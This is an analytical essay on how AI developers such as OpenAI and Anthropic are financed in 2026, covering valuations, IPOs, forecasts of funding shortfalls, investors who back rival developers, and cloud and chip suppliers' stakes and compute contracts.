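Investors' views of AI companies changed a lot within weeks that autumn. Reuters reported in early November that sentiment had cooled over the previous month, with some investors valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion for its planned listing. Two weeks later, the shares opened at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic would have received about $40 billion more if it had sold its new shares at that opening price. No change in its models or customers could explain such a large swing in two weeks.

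A lower valuation does relatively little harm by itself. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI's owners give up 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and 2.4% at $1.25 trillion. How much investors are willing to provide matters more. The $15 billion that OpenAI had not yet raised by mid-November is as much as Anthropic agreed to pay each year for xAI's data centers.

A developer that depends on outside money therefore has a timing problem, because its payments for compute are fixed years ahead while its funding depends on investors' mood when it raises money. It can protect itself by raising more than it needs while the mood is good, as Anthropic did, or by signing for less compute and risking a shortage if demand is strong.

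### Three warnings

In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030 and would have to fill the gap with debt, new shares or more sales (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). The bank projected cloud and infrastructure costs of $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030, including $620 billion in data center rent. It expected revenue to grow to $213 billion in 2030, with 44% of the world's adults using OpenAI's products.

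The projected shortfall is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a fairly small difference between large numbers. If costs were 10% higher, it would grow by $79 billion. HSBC calculated that if 20% of users paid instead of 10%, revenue would rise by $194 billion and almost close the shortfall.

OpenAI's $122 billion and $15 billion rounds since HSBC's forecast together equal two thirds of the $207 billion shortfall HSBC estimated. OpenAI's run-rate revenue has risen from about $20 billion to $50 billion, and it now needs to grow about 50% a year to reach HSBC's figure for 2030. It easily grew that fast in the summer of 2026, but keeping up that pace looks harder after two flat months. HSBC also called borrowing "possibly the most challenging avenue", but the big cloud companies then issued more bonds than ever. The $207 billion figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of what OpenAI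 still has to find, though the forecast runs to 2030 and could still turn out right about profits.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (June 2026), Wachter and Wachter asked what companies must expect if their spending makes sense. Jessica Wachter teaches finance at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the hedge fund Point72. They added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

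| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until the last dollar only just earns the return that investors require. In their model, the AI sector then wants this much capital:

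*K* = *z* × (*α*Ω / (*r* + *δ*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

Here *z* is the sector's productivity, *α* is the share of its income that goes to capital, *r* is the required return and *δ* is the rate at which equipment wears out. Ω is 1 if nobody expects another leap in productivity, and higher if they do. All else equal, the capital companies want rises in proportion to *z*. In this model, the spending expected for 2027 makes sense if the AI sector's productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter write that the companies risk bankruptcy without profits to match.

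Capital spending can rise much faster than productivity while companies expand their stock of equipment. Suppose a company owns $500 billion of equipment and replaces a fifth of it each year, for $100 billion. If productivity rises 2.7 times, it wants $1,350 billion of equipment. Buying the extra $850 billion over two years costs $425 billion a year on top of replacements, so its capital spending rises more than fivefold. After that, it needs only $270 billion a year for replacements. Even if the optimists are right about profits, capital spending could therefore fall by half unless another leap in productivity follows. Wachter and Wachter allow for such leaps, giving one even odds in each of two years, and calculate that the AI sector makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030.

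The model's weak point is its assumption that spending reveals sound expectations. A company may also build because it fears falling behind, and if all five do so, they can all overbuild. Some of the spending also isn't independent evidence, since the 2027 estimate for Amazon rests partly on its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Their ability to pay depends on investors who are impressed by how much everyone is building. The model also covers the whole AI sector, so it can't show which company gets the profits.

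The third warning came on November 26, 2026, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), in which the Bank's Financial Policy Committee assessed risks but did not forecast a crash. The committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also noted that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly, though spillovers between markets had so far been limited.

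The Bank of England expected hyperscalers' bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) attributed a figure of about $450 billion to the Bank in October. That figure presumably covers more kinds of debt and borrower. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion by adding leases, guarantees and promised purchases to existing debt. This total measures what the companies have committed to pay and is not a forecast of their losses.

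The bond figure suggests roughly where a limit might be. If hyperscalers doubled their bond sales in each of the next three years and other companies' sales stayed the same, AI would account for about 41% of new investment-grade bonds in 2029. Diversified funds would probably refuse to buy more AI bonds, or demand much higher interest, long before its share got that high. The Bank expects financing needs to rise further in 2027 and says AI may already be pushing up interest rates for everyone, including governments.

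### When a shortage of capital helps the leader

Whether tight markets widen or narrow the spending gap depends on who needs outside money more. A developer spends what it wants to, or as much as it can afford, whichever is less:

spending = the smaller of (planned spending) and (own money + outside capital)

Suppose the leader has $50 billion of its own money for compute and its rival has $30 billion.

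| Plans and available capital | Leader spends | Rival spends | Spending gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plan $60 billion, capital is plentiful | $60 billion | $60 billion | 1.0 |
| Same plans, investors give each at most $10 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | 1.5 |
| Leader plans $120 billion and rival $60 billion, capital is plentiful | $120 billion | $60 billion | 2.0 |
| Same plans, investors give each at most $30 billion | $80 billion | $60 billion | 1.3 |

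In the second row, the shortage limits only the weaker borrower, so the gap widens. In the fourth, the leader wants more than the market will fund, while the rival still gets everything it asks for, so the gap narrows. If investors provided nothing, the gap would be 1.7 in both cases, the ratio of the two companies' own money. A complete freeze therefore widens the gap if the leader had been spending less than 1.7 times as much as its rival, and narrows it if the leader had been spending more.

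In late 2026 the first pattern was closer to reality. Anthropic's net revenue was about 1.5 times OpenAI's. In November it also raised nearly eight times as much as OpenAI, which had so far received half of what it sought from investors. The difference in total capital raised is much smaller, with a ratio of at most 1.3. Anthropic has raised about $259 billion, while OpenAI had received more than $180 billion by September and another $15 billion in November. A freeze that began in December 2026 would still have favored Anthropic, because it had just built up its cash reserves.

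The second pattern, in which the market limits the leader's funding, becomes more likely as budgets grow. If the leader increased its spending 2.4 times a year, as Dean assumes, its budget would rise from $70 billion to about $400 billion in two years. Profits might cover much of that. If they didn't, the leader would need a listing on the scale of Anthropic's record one every few months, while a rival a third of its size could still rely on ordinary funding rounds.

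A freeze could also leave the gap unchanged. If the cloud companies that Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from can't sell enough bonds and cut back, both developers get fewer new chips. The commenter who answered the 2025 critique argued similarly that if every developer has to cut its research budget at once, none loses ground to a competitor that keeps spending.

Google would be in a better position than Anthropic or OpenAI, as the critic expected, because it can pay for a lot of AI research out of its other profits. Even so, Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). A long shortage of capital could widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI and still leave a different company in the lead.

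## Investors who fund rival developers

A shortage of capital is more likely to hurt all developers at once if they share investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least 95 investors in common, according to a PitchBook count cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Anthropic had about 300 investors and OpenAI about 230, so almost a third of Anthropic's investors and two fifths of OpenAI's also owned part of the other company. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, which gave the developer no new money.

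### Who owns more than one

Venture capital firms used to back only one company in a new market. A firm typically bought a large stake, took a seat on the board and saw the company's plans, so investing in a direct competitor looked like a conflict of interest. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it listed, and an Accel partner sat on its board. Facebook had raised only $2.4 billion by then, while Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026, far more than a few loyal firms could supply.

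Sound Ventures was among the first to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned part of OpenAI when it met Anthropic's executives around 2023, and it got permission from both companies' chief executives before investing in Anthropic. By February 2026, firms hardly needed such permission. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter were about to join Anthropic's new round, although Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* counted at least a dozen OpenAI backers that had also invested in Anthropic.

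The table below lists some of the overlaps. The mid-2025 entries come from Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) covers March 2026, and Anthropic (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* cover May 2026. The venture firms listed for xAI come from Mascarenhas's *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* and a Financial Times report quoted by OODA Loop. A dash means only that these reports mention no stake.

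| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | 2021, mid-2025 | May 2026 | 2024 |
| Fidelity | October 2024, mid-2025 | May 2026 | by October 2024 |
| Altimeter | October 2024, March 2026 | May 2026 | – |
| Dragoneer | mid-2025 ($2.8 billion) | May 2026 | – |
| Coatue | March and November 2026 | May 2026 | – |
| D1 Capital | mid-2025 | May 2026 | – |
| Blackstone | mid-2025 | May 2026 | – |
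| D.E. Shaw Ventures | March 2026 | May 2026 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | mid-2025, March 2026 | – | by October 2024 |

Three of the four firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May (Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia) had already invested in OpenAI. Sovereign wealth funds also back both companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led the venture part of OpenAI's March round, and Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's May round.

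SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026, so xAI's investors now own part of SpaceX. Herald Business, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that more than 700 investors hold stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is probably the number with a stake in at least one of the three, since PitchBook found only about 230 investors in OpenAI.

Financial investors that back both companies have mattered much more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), which left about a tenth for all other investors. In Anthropic's May round, investors other than the cloud companies supplied $50 billion, based on figures from Quartz (2026).

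### OpenAI's request of 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI tried to restore something like the old norm by asking investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to fund five companies: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever), the search company Perplexity and Glean, which sells search software to businesses. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024), in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, reported that the request wasn't legally binding and didn't cover existing investments. The Information quoted a source as saying there was no penalty for ignoring it. One investor who had invested a large sum said that OpenAI's objection alone wouldn't stop them from backing a rival.

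Elon Musk and xAI challenged the request in court, calling it a "fund no competitors" edict that broke antitrust law. Altman denied under oath that OpenAI had made this a condition of investing. He said that certain investors had ongoing access to confidential information, which OpenAI would cut off if they made non-passive investments in competitors. In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the practice, mainly because xAI had offered little evidence. xAI's chief financial officer declared that one OpenAI investor had turned the company down because of the edict, but xAI couldn't produce a statement from any investor. xAI also didn't dispute that it had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's backers.

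OpenAI was the clear favorite at the time, but its request didn't keep its investors away from its closest rival for long. S&P Global (2024) named nine investors in the October 2024 round, and at least four of them (Altimeter, Fidelity, Microsoft and Nvidia) owned part of Anthropic by September 2026. OpenAI may have delayed some of that money, and a year's delay can matter to a young company.

### Why back two companies if only one can win

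Owning stakes in two rival developers can make sense even to an investor who is sure that only one will prosper. Suppose one will end up worth $5 trillion and the other nothing, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning.

value of a company today = chance of winning × prize

The leader is then worth $3 trillion and the runner-up $2 trillion, ignoring interest and risk. Suppose investors are so enthusiastic about the leader that the market prices the two companies at $3.5 trillion and $1 trillion.

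| How an investor spends $100 | Leader wins | Runner-up wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the leader | $143 | $0 | $86 |
| Half on each | $71 | $250 | $143 |
| All on the runner-up | $0 | $500 | $200 |
| About $78 on the leader, $22 on the runner-up | $111 | $111 | $111 |

The runner-up is the better purchase even though it will probably lose. The winner will be worth $5 trillion, so the runner-up, priced at $1 trillion, needs only a 20% chance of winning to be worth buying, while the leader, priced at $3.5 trillion, needs 70%. The return in the last row is the same whichever company wins. Both companies together cost $4.5 trillion, so an investor who buys the same fraction of each makes 11%.

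As investors notice that the runner-up is underpriced, they buy its shares, and its valuation rises from $1 trillion toward its fair value of $2 trillion. This gives the company more to spend, because selling an 8% stake raises $160 billion at the fair valuation and only $80 billion at the low one. An 8% stake in the leader raises $280 billion when the leader is overpriced and $240 billion when it is fairly priced. Correcting both prices therefore cuts the leader's new capital from 3.5 times the runner-up's to 1.5 times.

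The ratio doesn't fall to 1, though. Investors looking for bargains correct an exaggerated lead, but the leader keeps whatever advantage its odds justify. At odds of 90 to 10, fair prices would let the leader raise nine times as much as its rival for the same percentage stake.

The example also treats the odds as fixed, which is doubtful when capital buys compute and compute improves models. If investors' enthusiasm gives the leader enough chips to raise its chance from 60% to 80%, the companies are worth $4 trillion and $1 trillion. The leader is then underpriced at $3.5 trillion, and the runner-up is fairly priced at $1 trillion. Investors who seemed to overpay for the leader would have helped to raise its value above what they paid.

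The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic have moved roughly as the example would suggest, although the two companies aren't in a race with a single prize. At the end of February 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, which implies odds of 69 to 31. In early March, Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, advised PitchBook's clients to put up to 6% of a portfolio into Anthropic and up to 2% into OpenAI, because he rated Anthropic the better business and it cost less than half as much. By November, the implied odds were 55 to 45 in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic's sales were overtaking OpenAI's over the same months, so investors would have paid more for Anthropic even if it hadn't started out cheap.

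### What pulls money toward the leader

Momentum can keep the leader's price too high for a long time. Investors offered about five times as much money as OpenAI's mid-2025 round could take, Fortune reported, and early backers complained that they got smaller allocations to make room for new ones. Investors who thought the price was too high couldn't easily bet against it, because shares in a private company are hard to short (borrow and sell).

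When investors offer a company five times as much money as it accepts in a funding round, some of the money it turns away can go to a competitor. Dragoneer's $2.8 billion investment in OpenAI took up about 10% of its funds, which must have made it harder to buy much more. Less than a year later, Dragoneer co-led Anthropic's round.

Fund managers may also overpay because missing the winner would be worse for them than a poor return. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the New York Times that few large funds want to say they missed both companies. In the example, an investor who buys shares in the leader at a $3.5 trillion valuation accepts a price that overvalues the company by $0.5 trillion, in order to probably own the winner. The same fear is a reason to own the runner-up too, since the leader has a 40% chance of losing.

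If a fund limits how much it holds in each AI company, it can still invest in rivals after reaching its limit on the leader, but a limit on the whole sector can prevent this. Suppose a $10 billion fund may keep at most 20% in AI, and holds $1.5 billion of the leader and $0.5 billion of the runner-up. If the leader's shares double, the fund has $3.5 billion in AI out of $11.5 billion, or about 30%. It can't buy more of the runner-up, however cheap, until it sells much of its stake in the leader, and private shares are slow to sell. Rolfes recommends both kinds of limit, with a combined limit of about 20% for five AI companies.

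### What stock market listings change

A private developer can choose its investors, so it can ask them not to fund its rivals, as OpenAI did in 2024. Once a developer's shares trade on an exchange, it can't stop its shareholders from also owning a competitor. SpaceX, which includes xAI, and Anthropic have now listed. OpenAI is still private and can still choose its investors.

Stock market listings also bring in index funds, which hold every company in a published list, usually in proportion to its market value. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 within about a month of its June listing (Rolfes 2026, *OpenAI*). Google's parent company was already in the index, so funds that track it have owned two frontier developers since then. They would own three if Anthropic joined.

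Index funds weighted by market value spread money across rivals in whatever ratio other investors have set, and never buy a runner-up because it is cheap. If OpenAI and Anthropic both listed at their November valuations, such a fund would put $55 into Anthropic for every $45 in OpenAI. If Anthropic's price then doubled, the fund would put $71 of each new $100 into Anthropic. Many indexes count only freely traded shares, which for now would reduce the weight of a company that has sold about 8% of its shares.

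Most of the money funds spend on these shares goes to other shareholders rather than to the developer. The buying still helps the developer by supporting the price at which it can later sell new shares. At the moment, Anthropic and SpaceX can benefit from this, but OpenAI can't.

### Do shared owners soften competition or spread knowledge?

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors own competing companies. The worry is that these investors have little to gain from competition between the companies. The best evidence that this changes what startups do comes from drug development. Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found that when a competitor makes progress on a similar drug, a startup that shares a venture investor with that competitor is less likely to advance its own drug and less likely to get more funding.

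The study covered 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 startups, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In one case, the venture firm NEA had backed two Boston companies, Rhythm and Intarcia, that were testing obesity drugs. When Rhythm's drug moved to the next stage of trials in 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which switched from obesity to diabetes. Taylor calls this a "horse race" strategy. When a shared investor withdrew money from a startup, other investors often didn't replace it.

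That saves society the cost of developing the same drug twice, but it also leaves fewer competing drugs. Taylor and his coauthors think both effects are real. In an earlier draft, Li, Liu and Taylor found the loss of competition only in limited circumstances, such as when a market had few competitors and investors held larger stakes.

Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, reached a more favorable result across all industries. Between 2000 and 2016, eight states began to let companies waive their right to sue investors and directors who take a business opportunity to another company, which made it safer to back two startups in one industry. Because the states changed their laws at different times, Eldar and Grennan could compare startups incorporated where the law had changed with those incorporated elsewhere. Their data cover about 15,000 startups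 from 1995 to 2018.

After the law changes, startups in the affected states were 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another startup in their industry. Eldar and Grennan used the changes to estimate the effects of sharing an investor. A startup with a shared investor raised 1.14 more rounds of funding, a large difference given that the median startup raised two. It was also less likely to fail and more likely to go public or be acquired. They found little or no effect where no venture investor sat on the startup's board, and took this as a sign that directors carry useful knowledge from one company to another. They acknowledge that something else about the states might explain part of the result.

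The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because companies in the same industry often don't compete. Two startups racing to treat the same disease do. Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, offers another reason, which is the order in which the investor bought. In his model a startup that succeeds alone is worth *R* to its investor. If both succeed, each is worth

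*R*(1 − *φ*), with *φ* between ½ and 1

where *φ* measures how closely they compete. Even at the lowest value, two successes are worth only 2 × *R*/2 = *R* together, the same as one. At *φ* = 1 they are worth nothing, because competition has eliminated the profits. An investor who owns two strong and similar companies may therefore prefer to favor one or even close the other.

Leccese studied technology startups from 2008 to 2021, sorted into about 200 narrow lines of business. Startups whose investor already backed a competitor raised at least 48% more venture capital than startups that shared no investor with a competitor. The competitors already in the portfolio did worse. Investors seem to choose better the second time and then to help the newer company more. When an investor backed both startups in the same year, both gained.

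The ways shared investors affect startups in these studies look weak at the frontier developers, although one case fits Leccese's pattern. Sequoia, Altimeter and Dragoneer invested in OpenAI first and Anthropic later, and Anthropic has done better since. But Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ each hold only 1% of Anthropic or slightly more, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), while Benchmark had 11% of Uber. NEA's withdrawal led Intarcia to abandon a drug, but a venture firm with 1% of Anthropic couldn't make it abandon a model against the founders' voting majority. And if OpenAI enforces the information rule that Altman described, it blocks much of the exchange of knowledge that Eldar and Grennan think helps startups.

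Research on shared ownership of listed companies is relevant now that AI developers are going public. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) show that shared owners encourage innovation when companies learn a lot from each other's inventions, and discourage it when their products mainly take each other's customers. OpenAI and Anthropic learn from each other and also compete for customers, so the theory gives no clear prediction for them. The kind of owner also matters. Borochin, Yang and Zhang (2018), in *Common Ownership Types and Their Effects on Innovation and Competition*, linked more and better-cited patents to shared owners that hold a few companies for a long time, a description that doesn't fit index funds.

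### The effect on the spending gap

Investors who backed both OpenAI and Anthropic put money into whichever was behind. Sequoia and Altimeter, both OpenAI backers, bought into Anthropic when it was the smaller company. Coatue helped lead Anthropic's round in May and then OpenAI's in November, after Anthropic had moved ahead. These purchases are on record, but their effect on the spending gap depends on what would have happened without them.

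An extreme case gives a rough limit on how much these investors affected the May round. Suppose all $50 billion that didn't come from cloud companies came from investors in OpenAI, and the old norm had kept them out. Anthropic would have raised $209 billion in total instead of $259 billion, and its lead over OpenAI's $195 billion would have shrunk from a factor of 1.3 to about 1.1. If those investors had given the $50 billion to OpenAI instead, OpenAI would have led by a factor of 1.2. The real effect was surely smaller, since other investors would have replaced some of the money.

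The overlap in investors probably narrowed the gap while OpenAI led, then helped Anthropic build its own lead. It doesn't guarantee the runner-up equal funding. In November, even investors who were happy to own both companies supplied only half of what OpenAI sought.

The drug studies suggest that shared ownership could widen the gap between rival developers. Investors with stakes in both can compare them closely, and if they all decide that one has lost, two fifths of its backers might stop funding it at about the same time. Nobody has seen this happen to a frontier developer. It would matter less to a company like OpenAI, which got nine tenths of its March round from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

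## Cloud and chip companies as suppliers, owners and competitors

Amazon and Nvidia supplied much of the money in OpenAI's March funding round. They also earn money from the compute OpenAI uses, because Amazon rents it data center capacity and Nvidia makes most of the chips it runs on. Such investors can profit from a developer even if its shares never rise, so they judge an investment differently than a fund would.

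Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest backers, rent chips to the company, keep a fee when they resell its models and own 28% of it, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They also sell competing models, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

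### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100 equivalents, almost 4 million of which were its own TPU chips. Meta owned roughly 10%, which leaves at least 35% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

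OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the compute they used, though they ran perhaps a sixth of the compute operating worldwide. The companies that owned compute used much of it for purposes other than their own frontier models. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business and about half of Meta's ran recommendation systems in mid-2025, before Meta focused more on frontier models. Meta also began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in AI data centers. Ownership matters most when a contract ends, because the owner decides who gets the chips next.

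### From exclusive pairs to shared suppliers

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019 also made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Had that lasted, OpenAI could have grown only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build data centers. The companies ended the exclusive cloud arrangement in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), but Microsoft kept the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses, index.vn reported.

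Later that month the two companies renegotiated. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

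That share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and it no longer depends on technical progress, so a breakthrough of the kind in AGI scenarios wouldn't change what OpenAI owes. The original partnership had an "AGI clause", which would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity once OpenAI achieved AGI.

Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that share at 20%. The end of these payments may explain part of the $20 billion difference between OpenAI's gross and net run rates.

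OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could affect the spending gap more. If the 20% share applies to all of OpenAI's sales and its reported revenue includes that money, OpenAI owes Microsoft about $10 billion a year at its current run rate, until the payments reach the cap. That would leave OpenAI $40 billion to spend, compared with $73–76 billion net for Anthropic, and raise the ratio between them from 1.5 to about 1.9.

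OpenAI and Anthropic now buy from many of the same suppliers. The OpenAI figures below come from index.vn and from AIStockWire's compute contract tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). They are less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has made no public filing.

| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts | Anthropic's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | at least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 |
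| Oracle | about $300 billion | – |
| Amazon | $138 billion, mostly over eight years | at least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | signed in 2025 | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
| CoreWeave | amount not given | added in April 2026 |
| SpaceX | – | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Amazon and Google agreed minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem. It also buys from smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found an $11.6 billion commitment to the network company Akamai that appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

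Some individual products are still exclusive. Amazon, for instance, is the only outside cloud company that may distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform for businesses. But neither developer can now keep the other off the big clouds, and a shortage at one supplier no longer stops a developer from growing.

### Large stakes without votes

| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion at the IPO price | up to $50 billion, agreed in February 2026 |
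| Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | – |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025, plus shares at the IPO | major shareholder, first invested in 2019 |
| Nvidia | up to $10 billion, promised in November 2025, plus $10 billion at the IPO | joined the March 2026 round |

Amazon and Google together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the IPO price. Amazon's gain was large partly because it first invested through notes, which are loans that convert into shares at a fixed price. Its notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the $83 IPO price, each dollar of those loans converts into $16 to $40 of shares. Amazon could have raised its stake to 23.6% by converting its remaining notes, but it chose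 not to waive a limit on its ownership.

The two companies can't vote any of these shares. They hold Class N stock, which Anthropic created mainly for strategic business partners and which generally carries a vote only after the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic's success but can't use its shares to make Anthropic rent more computing power from Amazon.

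Investment contracts give Amazon and Google more influence over Anthropic. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google had promised up to $20 billion beyond its March investment, partly tied to Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. It could subtract up to $10 billion from that commitment for shares it bought at the IPO. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past, but if its sales fell short, Google could delay the money when Anthropic needed it most.

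In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on earlier contracts of this kind between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that the contracts could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about them.

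Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Lina Khan, who had opened the American inquiry as the commission's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. By then most of the exclusivity had ended, but the spending requirements had grown much larger. The concern about information also remained, since Anthropic acknowledges that cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms on their platforms.

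### Investment that returns as purchases

In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. The same deal committed Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft buys many of the chips it needs to supply that capacity from Nvidia, so part of each company's investment can return to it as sales.

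Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends all the money on the company's cloud. If the capacity costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for shares that would cost a financial investor $10 billion. It can therefore accept a higher share price, which helps the developer raise money. The cloud company also reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything, so its sales figures make demand look stronger than it is.

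*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for equipment it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. This arrangement lets Anthropic use the chips before its customers have paid for them, but its customers or investors must eventually cover the debt.

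Most of the money in the larger deals can't come from the suppliers. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, or 27% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon has invested $18 billion, or 16% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Including money promised but not yet paid, the shares rise to about 35% for Google and 30% for Amazon. Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI equals 36% of OpenAI's contracts with Amazon. Circular investment can start a buildout or help a developer through a bad year, but customers and other investors have to cover roughly two thirds of the spending.

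### A rival's data center for rent

xAI used its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models until Anthropic began renting it in May 2026. SpaceX disclosed a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. That is the $15 billion a year that Epoch AI reported, and Anthropic has since agreed to pay much more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings.

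| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run their course | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | after three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the rent is about $37 billion a year. The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Anthropic was paying around $5.30 an hour for each. Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024 is about $1.95 an hour per H100e. Many of the newer chips are more powerful than an H100, so the price per unit of compute rose by less than the difference between these two prices, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

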